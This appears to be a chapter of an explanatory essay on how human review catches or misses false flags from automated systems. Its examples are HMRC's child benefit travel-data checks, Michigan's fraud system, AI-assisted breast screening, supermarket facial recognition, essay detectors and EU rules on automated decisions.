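In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the program decide fraud cases. Trained staff now make every finding and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. By August 2017, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Lawsuits over the system led to a settlement.

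### Travel records and child benefit

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after HMRC approves a claim, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. HMRC compared its list of claimants with the Home Office's international travel records to find people who had moved abroad without reporting it.

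The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that the travel records consist mainly of details airlines send before departure, so they can include journeys nobody made. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where somebody lived.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that these people still worked in the UK. This took judgement, because a company director or somebody with an international employer can be on a UK payroll while living abroad. The payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, and other routine checks removed 79.

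HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It eventually ruled 2,245 of them ineligible, which was 61% of the people whose payments it had stopped and 54% of all the matches investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

The travel match wrongly flagged roughly 2,000 of the 198,000 eligible claimants in the sample. That is a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same as the invented system's. But over half of the travel match's hits were true, because the base rate was over 100 times higher than in the invented system. At least 1.1% of the sample was ineligible, if HMRC's rulings were right.

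### The check that temporary staff could not do

HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use staff experienced in tax credit compliance, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them to do at the outset and moved it to the end. Officials agreed to the move at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing its risk. Before the rollout, HMRC had assessed the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

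Two other changes made the scheme harder on eligible families. The Home Office search now covered absences over the past five years instead of the past 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Anyone whose recorded trip was to a country in the European Economic Area also received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot.

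HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries by the end of October and suspended payments at the start of each. It told the auditors that a member of staff, not an automated system, had made each decision to suspend. But without the payroll records, those staff had little evidence to weigh against the travel data.

The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* describes some of the parents affected. One mother lost her payments because she had apparently failed to return from Norway. She had never gone, because the wedding she was due to attend was cancelled. Another had been in intensive care with sepsis when she was supposed to be flying. HMRC told a single parent in east Yorkshire, who had no passport, that she had moved to Spain.

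Families in Northern Ireland were especially at risk of false flags because many flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, where the Home Office had no record of their return. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a senior official telling MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. In the rollout, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people there and eventually confirmed that 744 were eligible. Precision in Northern Ireland was 10%, about a quarter of the rate for the rollout as a whole.

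By the end of October, HMRC had trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check. HMRC restored 5,327 payments automatically by the middle of November. Since the staff could learn a useful version of the check within weeks, they could probably have done it before HMRC stopped anyone's money. At a hypothetical 15 minutes a check, the 5,240 enquiries HMRC opened in its busiest week would have occupied about 35 full-time staff. HMRC had hired 180 people for the expansion, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). HMRC then had to handle over 22,500 phone calls from claimants.

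### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The table gives the auditors' figures for the matches that HMRC investigated, as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check before payments stopped | 527 (13%) | 0 |
| Cleared by payroll check after payments stopped | 0 | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways after payments stopped | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
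| Ruled ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing payroll check does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom that check cleared, whether it came early or late. Moving the check changed how many eligible families temporarily lost their payments, but not how many of the matched families had left the country.

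The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision in autumn 2025 to let people confirm by phone, without sending documents, that they lived in the UK. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC adds that the simpler payroll check favoured claimants. The five-year search may also have contributed, because it could pick up absences from which people had long since returned, and even absences from before the child was born.

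The phone calls could explain the lower figure in two ways. Some people living abroad may have kept their benefit by making a false statement, or the pilot, which demanded documents, may have cut off eligible people who could not produce them. The totals fit either explanation, so the pilot's 54% is not necessarily the more accurate figure.

The number of families wrongly affected also depends on who is counted. The National Audit Office's online summary says that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants. That figure appears to exclude the 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared, whose payments HMRC had also stopped. The two groups total 14,156.

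### The people who never replied

In both stages, HMRC ended the payments of anyone who did not respond. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that it had found 1,109 people non-compliant. Another 5,600 had not answered letters or phone calls, and he said somebody in that position "is deemed to have left the country". He expected the final share of ineligible claimants to be between 30% and 50%.

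HMRC later found recording errors in the figures it had given MPs, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks (2026) gives the corrected monthly figures in a letter to the committee.

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Ruled ineligible | Still open | Share of closed cases ruled ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
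| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC closed about 9,500 cases in January and February and ruled against the claimant in roughly nine out of ten. Together with Marks's evidence, this suggests that most of the 9,300 people it now counts as ineligible never replied. Neither his figures nor the auditors' separate people who never replied from people HMRC had shown to be abroad. The timing also explains why news reports in December said only 4% of the families had been claiming wrongly, while the official figure in March was 40%. The March figure counted as ineligible the people who hadn't replied, nearly all of whom were missing from the earlier figure.

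Failure to reply is still evidence that a family has emigrated. A family that has left may never see a letter sent to its old address, while a family in Britain that loses £27 a week will usually notice and call. But some eligible people do not respond. The parent in east Yorkshire ignored HMRC's letter because she thought it was a scam, and contacted HMRC only when her money failed to arrive. Each year HMRC also asks a random selection of claimants to get in touch, and not all of them do, according to HMRC's *Child Benefit letter testing*.

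About 14% of the people whom HMRC ruled ineligible in the pilot later had the decision overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC originally reported that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries found non-compliance. That figure later fell to 61%, and appeals on that scale would account for most of the drop. In the rollout, the number ruled ineligible has fallen by about 300 since February, and Marks expects the remaining challenges to lower the rate by about one percentage point.

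If an agency counts families who don't reply as ineligible, its flags can also look more accurate when its letters become harder to answer. Suppose a system flags 1,000 families, of whom 400 have left the country, and the agency rightly stops all 400 payments. If 5% of the other 600 families never reply, the agency wrongly cuts off 30 of them and records that 43% of its flags were true. If a longer form raises the share who never reply to 20%, the agency wrongly cuts off 120 families and records 52%. To find out how many of the families who don't reply are eligible, an agency would have to trace a random sample of them another way, such as by visiting them or calling the child's school.

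### Savings, compensation and the restart

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected for the year. The £60 million includes savings from any family that still lives in Britain but never replied. Based on the pilot, HMRC had predicted a return of £14 for every £1 spent, but the auditors reported in June that HMRC had not yet worked out the revised costs, including the cost of fixing the problems. Marks now expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million the government forecast in 2024.

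By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It cites the low total and the low number of complaints as a sign of how claimants fared. But people received compensation only if they asked for it and could show financial loss or distress, so the total is weak evidence of how the other 14,000 or so claimants fared. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for payments to resume. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

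The scheme restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, rising to 100 in late April. Staff again check payroll records first. Families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, then another month before it makes a final decision. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. A separate team checked every case until the end of June.

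By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650, ruling nearly half of those claimants ineligible. It is too early to tell whether this is an improvement on 39%, as Marks presents it, because the share ruled ineligible in the first rollout went from 19% to 8% and then to 41% as different kinds of case closed.

### Who found the mistakes

Even in the pilot, the staff's payroll check cleared only 527 of the 1,938 eligible people who had been flagged (27%). The other 1,411 lost their payments until they showed that they lived in the UK. A payroll check cannot clear people who are self-employed or live on benefits, and The Detail reports that these groups make up most of the cases.

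In the rollout, the late payroll check cleared about 38% of the eligible people, and the other 62% had to make their own case. The split is approximate because HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent evidence, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). HMRC restored the payroll check only after claimants had phoned in growing numbers and MPs and journalists had taken up their cases. The complaint figures HMRC was monitoring did not increase.

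One reason to ask the person flagged is that a mother knows whether she got on the plane, and she may have a bank statement or school letter that officials can't look up. HMRC also argued that contacting under 2% of claimants was less of a burden than asking all 6.9 million families to confirm their details regularly. These arguments support sending a letter, but not stopping payments the same day. HMRC justified the same-day stop by pointing to the high share of ineligible claims in its pilot, but at the pilot's rate, that meant stopping payments to about two eligible families for every three ineligible ones.

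In Michigan, many mistakes remained when correction depended on people appealing. Appeals settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases from those two years, about 7%. The people in the other 62,784 cases had not appealed, so an official could have assumed they accepted the finding. When the state reviewed the cases again, it withdrew 70% of the accusations, some nearly four years after making them.

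## When does checking remove most false flags before they do harm?

Breast screening checks a flag before anyone is treated, whereas the child benefit rollout stopped payments before checking. A suspicious mammogram leads only to more tests, and doctors treat a woman only if those tests find cancer. Most women called back after screening are healthy, and they go home untreated after the extra tests. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers found in 2024/25, or nine for every 1,000 women screened.

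People raise many of these flags, with or without help from software, so screening is only partly a matter of staff checking a machine, but the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a machine raises the first suspicion.

### A thousand women

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023, just over half of them with software support. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the images with a senior colleague, and they call the woman back only if the images still seem suspicious after that discussion. She may then have an ultrasound, further X-ray views or an MRI scan. About a quarter of the women called back have a biopsy, in which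 a doctor removes a little tissue for a laboratory to examine.

| Stage | Women, per 1,000 screened | Of these, without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 1,000 | 994 | 0.6% |
| Discussed by the radiologists | 118 | 111 | 5% |
| Called back for more tests | 42 | 36 | 15% |
| Sent for biopsy | 10 | 4 | 60% |

Six women in 1,000 end up with a diagnosis. The table leaves out cancers that the screening missed.

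The discussion clears about 68% of the healthy women under suspicion without any new test. The further imaging then clears 88% of the healthy women who remain. If it clears no one who has cancer, its likelihood ratio is about 8.5, close to the invented reviewer's 9. So the imaging does well because 15% of the women who reach it have cancer and a more decisive test follows it, not because it is extraordinarily accurate.

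The same process would work much less well on the invented system's flags. If the discussion and the imaging cleared the same shares of its 9,999 false flags and none of its 90 true ones, about 380 false flags would remain, making up four in every five of the remaining flags. Clearing those would take a check as decisive as a biopsy.

Among women screened without software, the radiologists called back 97 of every 1,000 who were attending for the first time and 26 of every 1,000 who had attended before. About 8% of the first-timers called back had cancer, compared with about 20% of the returning women called back. One likely reason is that returning women have earlier mammograms for comparison, which can show that an odd-looking patch has been there for years.

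Under England's official *Breast screening care pathway*, a woman with a suspicious mammogram must have a diagnosis before she can be treated. In the exceptional case where the tests are inconclusive, the clinic calls her back again.

### More cancers from fewer readings

Software can change both who gets called back and how much work radiologists do to decide. The best evidence is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with software. The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the software group, one radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

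*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers among 1,110 women called back in the software group, and 262 among 1,027 in the other group. The software group had 76 more cancers detected, with only seven more false callbacks. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the software group, 61,248 instead of 109,692.

The final results, from January 2026, cover the cancers that screening missed, called interval cancers because they come to light between a clear screen and the next one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these in the software group and 93 in the group without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial only had to show that software was not appreciably worse, and it did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography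 screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with software and 73.8% without, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A Spanish study went further and let the software clear examinations it rated low-risk without a radiologist looking at them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The study compared this procedure with ordinary double reading among 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The workload fell by 63.6%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but callbacks also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Each extra cancer therefore came with about six extra false callbacks, whereas Sweden had one extra false callback for every 11 extra cancers.

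The table adds the German results, which are statistically adjusted, and a Danish comparison from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field.

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000, without → with software | Healthy women called back per 1,000, without → with software |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 → 6.4 | 14.5 → 14.6 |
| Germany | 5.7 → 6.7 | 33 → 31 |
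| Spain | 6.3 → 7.3 | 42 → 48 |
| Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 | 24 → 16 |

Radiologists found more cancers with the software in all four studies, but its effect on false callbacks varied. Only the Swedish study was randomised. In the German study, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. They used it more often for easy cases, which the researchers had to correct for. Together, the studies suggest that software helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, and that its effect on false flags depends on how a programme uses it.

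In the German software group, radiologists also called back 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 callbacks per cancer, compared with about seven for the programme as a whole. Closing the lowest-scoring cases automatically looked sensible in the invented example. Here it would have spared 1,885 healthy women a callback but missed 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers.

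### What the healthy women pay

At each visit, the 36 healthy women in 1,000 who get a callback spend some time believing they may have cancer, and four of them have a needle put into the breast. England invites women every three years from 50 up to 71, or about seven times. At the German rates, about one woman in five would have at least one false callback over seven visits, if having one doesn't make another more likely.

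Healthy women are called back for extra tests more often in the United States than in Sweden. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which general radiologists called back 9.06% of women without software and 10.4% with it. Fewer than one in 20 of the women called back had cancer. In the Swedish software group, radiologists called back 2.1% of women, and nearly a third of those had cancer. Much of the difference must come from how readily radiologists call women back, so the number of healthy women who have extra tests depends partly on policy.

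Overdiagnosis is a harder problem because no amount of checking removes it. NHS England acknowledges that some women receive treatment for slow-growing cancers that might never have come to light or harmed them. In such a case the biopsy correctly shows that the tissue is cancerous, but it doesn't show whether the cancer would ever have hurt the woman, which is what she needs to know. Similarly, a police camera can correctly identify someone whom the police have no reason to arrest.

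Finding more cancers may mean more overdiagnosis. MASAI found 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer between screens. Many of the other 65 would probably have surfaced later, but some might never have. The higher hit rate does not rule this out, since an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a hit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection would produce this pattern, but harmless cancers are small too. A better reason for optimism is that 53 of the 76 were invasive, and about half of the extra in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) were of the most aggressive grade.

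The German results are less reassuring. With software, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. That increase accounts for more than half of the additional cancers found there.

### Two shop staff and one photograph

Supermarket staff have only minutes to check a facial recognition match, and no definitive test, as a biopsy is in medicine, to confirm it. From February to September 2024, the grocery group Foodstuffs North Island tried live facial recognition in 25 New Zealand shops to spot people who had earlier been violent, abusive or caught stealing. Two trained staff members had to agree on every match before anyone acted. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports 226 million face scans, many of them of the same people, and 1,742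 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

About 31% of the alerts went unconfirmed. Some of these were presumably false matches that the staff caught. Others may have been correct matches with people who left before the staff could find them. If the confirmations were right, the software's precision could therefore have been higher than 69%.

Staff sometimes confirmed false matches. They approached nine people who were not the person on the watchlist and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error and judged that the benefits outweighed the harm. An evaluator estimated that the system had prevented more than 100 serious incidents.

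Nine mistakes in seven months is a less impressive record when measured against the number of people staff approached. Consumer NZ, a consumer group working from an earlier count of five mistakes, pointed out that staff had spoken to only around 875 people, about half of those flagged. Nine mistakes would be roughly one in every 97 approaches. Nobody knows how many of the people staff left alone had also been misidentified.

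The headline figure of nine is uncertain because the stores' records are incomplete. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the inquiry's estimate that the two-person check failed for up to 13 alerts. Sagen adds 104 alerts where the notes do not make clear whether the match was right, whether staff approached the person, or both, and treats all 117 as potential failures. That total is 13 times the headline figure, but it is an upper limit, since an incomplete note does not prove a mistaken identity.

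The two staff members were also poorly placed to correct each other's mistakes. interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* explains that alerts went to a handheld device, which showed an extreme close-up of the face without hair or clothing. The Commissioner thought this made it harder to judge a match and to find the right shopper in the aisles, so some of the nine may have been bystanders the software had never matched. Poor watchlist photographs, which can mislead both staff members at once, contributed to one serious mistake.

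An innocent shopper may have no way to prove on the spot that the match is wrong. The current rules, in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), allow a watchlist entry without a name, because the shop often has only camera footage of the original incident. If the entry has no name, a shopper can't use her driving licence to prove that she is not the woman in the photograph.

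The group has since raised the score needed for an alert from 90% at the start of the trial to 93%, and it trains staff to also check the shop's ordinary camera footage. Checking the footage may help more than the higher threshold, because the footage can show height, build and clothes that the close-up left out.

Similar systems are spreading in Britain. Sainsbury's plans to have facial recognition in up to 200 supermarkets by the end of 2026, up from just over 55, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). One of its shops has already wrongly ejected a customer after an alert. As evidence that the system works, the company says 90% of the people identified do not come back. That figure would also include innocent customers who were ejected and never returned.

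### Essays flagged as machine-written

Teachers have plenty of time to check a flagged essay, but they may have no evidence beyond the text that the flag was based on.

Most flags may be true here, because using a language model for coursework isn't rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector has the invented system's rates, 90% and 1%. It flags 180 of the machine-written essays and 8 of the 800 honest ones, so 96% of its flags are true. The eight honest students are still in serious trouble, because their teacher can't tell their essays from the other 180 by rereading them. Rereading may even harm them, because teachers in the Chinese experiment who saw a high detector score then gave the essay lower marks for logic.

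Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off its detector in August 2023, largely for reasons like these. The vendor, Turnitin, put the false-alarm rate at 1%. Vanderbilt replied that it had submitted 75,000 papers the previous year, so about 750 students could have been falsely flagged. It also complained that Turnitin did not explain how the detector decided what to flag. Detectors and language models have both changed a lot since then, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to current detectors. The complaint about missing explanations would hold at almost any error rate, because students can't rebut a flag without knowing what triggered it.

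Reviewers can find new evidence for some essays. A word processor may have saved earlier versions, the student may have notes, and a teacher can ask her to explain her argument in person. This evidence is much less conclusive than a biopsy, because someone can type out a machine's text by hand over several evenings, and an honest student may be too nervous to defend her own essay. But it comes from outside the flagged text, so it can provide grounds for rejecting the flag that a second reading can't. If the university finds no such evidence, it has only the detector's score and should clear the student.

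### Can a second model do the checking?

A shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a practical reason to want software as the second reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts Britain's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. In one part of the British research, software took over arbitration, which decides whether to call a woman back when two readers disagree. Among 50,000 women, it did about as well as the human arbitrators, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

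Even software that matches a human arbitrator may remove few false flags, because the arbitrator looks at the same images as everyone else. In 2021, *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reported a test of software on 2,257 examinations that had already led to a callback. At a very low threshold, meant to lose few cancers, the software would have prevented 30% of the false callbacks and lost about 6% of the cancers that the readers had caught. The share of callbacks that were true would have risen from 12.8% to 16.5%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, compared with about 8.5 for the new imaging in Germany.

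The weak result suggests that the software and the radiologists were making the same mistakes. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes a commercial system tested on 26,693 ordinary American mammograms. At the setting where it caught 94% of the cancers, it flagged 41% of the healthy women. If the 2021 system had been about as good, and its errors had been unrelated to the radiologists', it would have upheld around 41% of their false callbacks while keeping 94% of the cancers. Instead, it upheld 70% of the false callbacks. The comparison is only suggestive because the programs and the women were different, but it is consistent with the face-matching experiments, where people also tended to misjudge the pairs that software got wrong.

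Two models can also share errors with each other, as the paired language models did. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* draws on 129,385 Norwegian screening mammograms scored by two models, so researchers could count how often both give a high score to the same healthy woman. This overlap matters because there are so many false flags to remove. The data include 947 cancers, and the top 5% of scores covers about 6,470 examinations. Even if one model put every cancer in that group, 85% of its flags would be false.

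Software has done better as a second look at cases that people were about to clear. In the German study, it alerted radiologists to a suspicious area in 2,233 examinations they had judged normal. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and discussion of those cases led to 541 callbacks. Of the women called back, 204 (38%) had cancer, well above the programme's usual 15%. Some of these women would have been called back anyway because the other radiologist had spotted the problem, and some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may also have been right. It probably helped that the radiologists had formed an opinion before seeing the alert, and that the alert showed them where to look instead of just giving a verdict.

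In fraud or security work, the value of a second model depends mainly on what it can look up. If it can query the payroll database or write to the employer, it may find evidence that contradicts the flag, and then it hardly matters whether the two models reason in similar ways.

### What a check needs in order to work

Reviewers first need new evidence, and the larger the share of false flags, the stronger that evidence must be. A check as strong as breast imaging would still leave most of the invented system's flags false, while a much weaker one might be enough for an essay detector whose flags are already 96% true. If no record, test or interview available to staff is strong enough, the institution should raise the threshold or treat a flag only as a reason to ask questions.

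Reviewers also need the evidence before the harm occurs. HMRC's payroll check kept eligible families from losing money only when staff did it before payments stopped. Supermarkets have the least time to check, since a shopper may leave within ten minutes, but they can still choose a milder first step, such as watching her instead of ejecting her. A longer check can also do harm because waiting is distressing, as it is for women between a callback and a biopsy result.

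Reviewers need the power to clear a flag, and using it should be routine. The German radiologists cleared 64% of the women whom at least one of them had found suspicious. The rule for inconclusive checks is just as important. The supermarket group's rules give shoppers the benefit of the doubt, because nobody acts unless two people confirm the match. HMRC let the flag stand when a family did not reply, and stopped their payments for good.

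Finally, someone has to find out whether the flags were correct, including those the reviewers cleared. Cancer screening can do this because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years. The MASAI trial waited two years after screening to count missed cancers. Missed frauds and machine-written essays are rarely discovered unless someone looks for them, so institutions that check for these would have to investigate a random sample of cleared cases.

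Privacy rules can make it harder to recheck staff decisions. Foodstuffs North Island keeps a record of each alert for three years for audits, but it deletes the shopper's image from the system at midnight on the day of the alert. This protects people who have done nothing wrong, but an auditor who opens the record a week later can see that two members of staff confirmed a match and not whether the faces were alike. Securely keeping the images from a small random sample of alerts for a few days would let someone who doesn't know what the staff decided judge the pairs again.

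## What do laws that require human review ask of it?

A company or agency in the European Union can break the law by acting on a flag that nobody has checked, even if the flag is correct. The duty to involve a person governs how an institution reaches a decision, and is separate from liability, which determines who pays when a decision harms somebody.

The main legal requirement for human review is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person has explicitly consented, the automated decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it. The last exception matters to benefit agencies because the GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise.

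Where an exception lets software decide alone, the person affected must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Rights like these help only people who use them, and few of the people Michigan accused of fraud appealed, although the state later withdrew most of the accusations.

The word "solely" also leaves an obvious loophole, since an organization could employ someone who approves whatever the software produces. Two courts dealt with versions of this problem in 2023.

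### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data behind its assessment, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

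In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The judges held that if a score plays a "determining role" in this way, producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal to OQ, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the bank would not know how the score worked.

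By the same reasoning, a vendor's flag could count as the decision if the institution nearly always follows it. The evidence in the SCHUFA case concerned how consistently banks followed the score, not what their staff did before refusing a loan. The judgment does not set a threshold for how often banks must follow a score before it counts as the decision.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software is a poor guide to the quality of the review. Nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's face matches are correct, so a perfect reviewer would uphold over 99% of them and appear to be approving them without checking. In the invented example, a reviewer who upheld one flag in ten at random would accept nine true flags and about 1,000 false ones. The review would be worthless because precision would stay at 0.9%, yet nobody could say that the software had determined the outcome, since the reviewer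 rejected nine-tenths of its flags.

### What Uber could not show

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's defence that software had flagged the drivers, but two members of its risk team had made the final decision, following written protocols that told them to look at facts beyond the software's output. The two had to agree, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, and a lower court had accepted this description as proof of "meaningful human intervention".

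The appeal court wanted evidence that the staff had influenced the decisions. Uber had not explained how they did so, and the judges saw no sign that it had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. They ruled that Uber had dismissed those three by automated means alone. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which made it plausible enough that a person had really been involved.

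WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the litigation, adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown that its checks were much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The word "symbolic" comes from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that under these guidelines a merely symbolic intervention does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An interview is better evidence of more than symbolic review than a protocol is, because a driver may know something that the software and the file leave out, but it doesn't prove that anybody listened. The ruling on the fourth driver also doesn't show that the fraud finding was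 correct.

According to WageIndicator, the court ruled the same day on a claim against Ola, another ride-hailing company, by drivers who wanted to know about the "fraud probability score" Ola gave them. In the Uber and Ola cases, the judges largely granted the drivers' requests for information. They held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, and that the drivers needed enough detail to understand the reasons for a decision.

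But they limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Amsterdam reading, an institution that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to give this explanation, although a person disputing a flag needs it just as much. Eight months later, the SCHUFA judgment partly closed this gap by treating a decisive score as itself an automated decision.

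### Suspending people before anyone looks

Human review may come too late even if it happens before the final decision. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

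Uber has appealed. According to a Reuters report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed each case before the account was permanently closed, and that it never automated any permanent closure. If the fine stands, an institution that lets software cut off someone's income cannot rely on a person reviewing the case afterwards.

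HMRC also stopped child benefit payments before it had checked the payroll records, but said a member of staff had made each decision to suspend them. The legal question would be whether those staff, who had little information except travel data, were meaningfully involved.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more specific about what a reviewer needs. Its oversight duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, education, hiring, lending and public benefits.

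Article 14 requires vendors to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Vendors must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong suggestions misled even the trained doctors in the trial Sánchez describes.

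Article 26 requires the institution to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per flag and no maximum caseload. "Support" could arguably include enough colleagues to do the work, but an institution might appoint a well-trained reviewer with full authority and allow her 30 seconds a case.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. The institution may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks should keep the first person's answer from influencing the second's, but both people will usually compare the same two images, so they may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so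 it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates in the table come from Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

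| Duty | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: no significant decision by software alone, with exceptions | May 2018 | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 5: no adverse legal decision based solely on a live police face match | February 2025 | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy of staff | February 2025 | Applies in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Starts 2 December 2027 |
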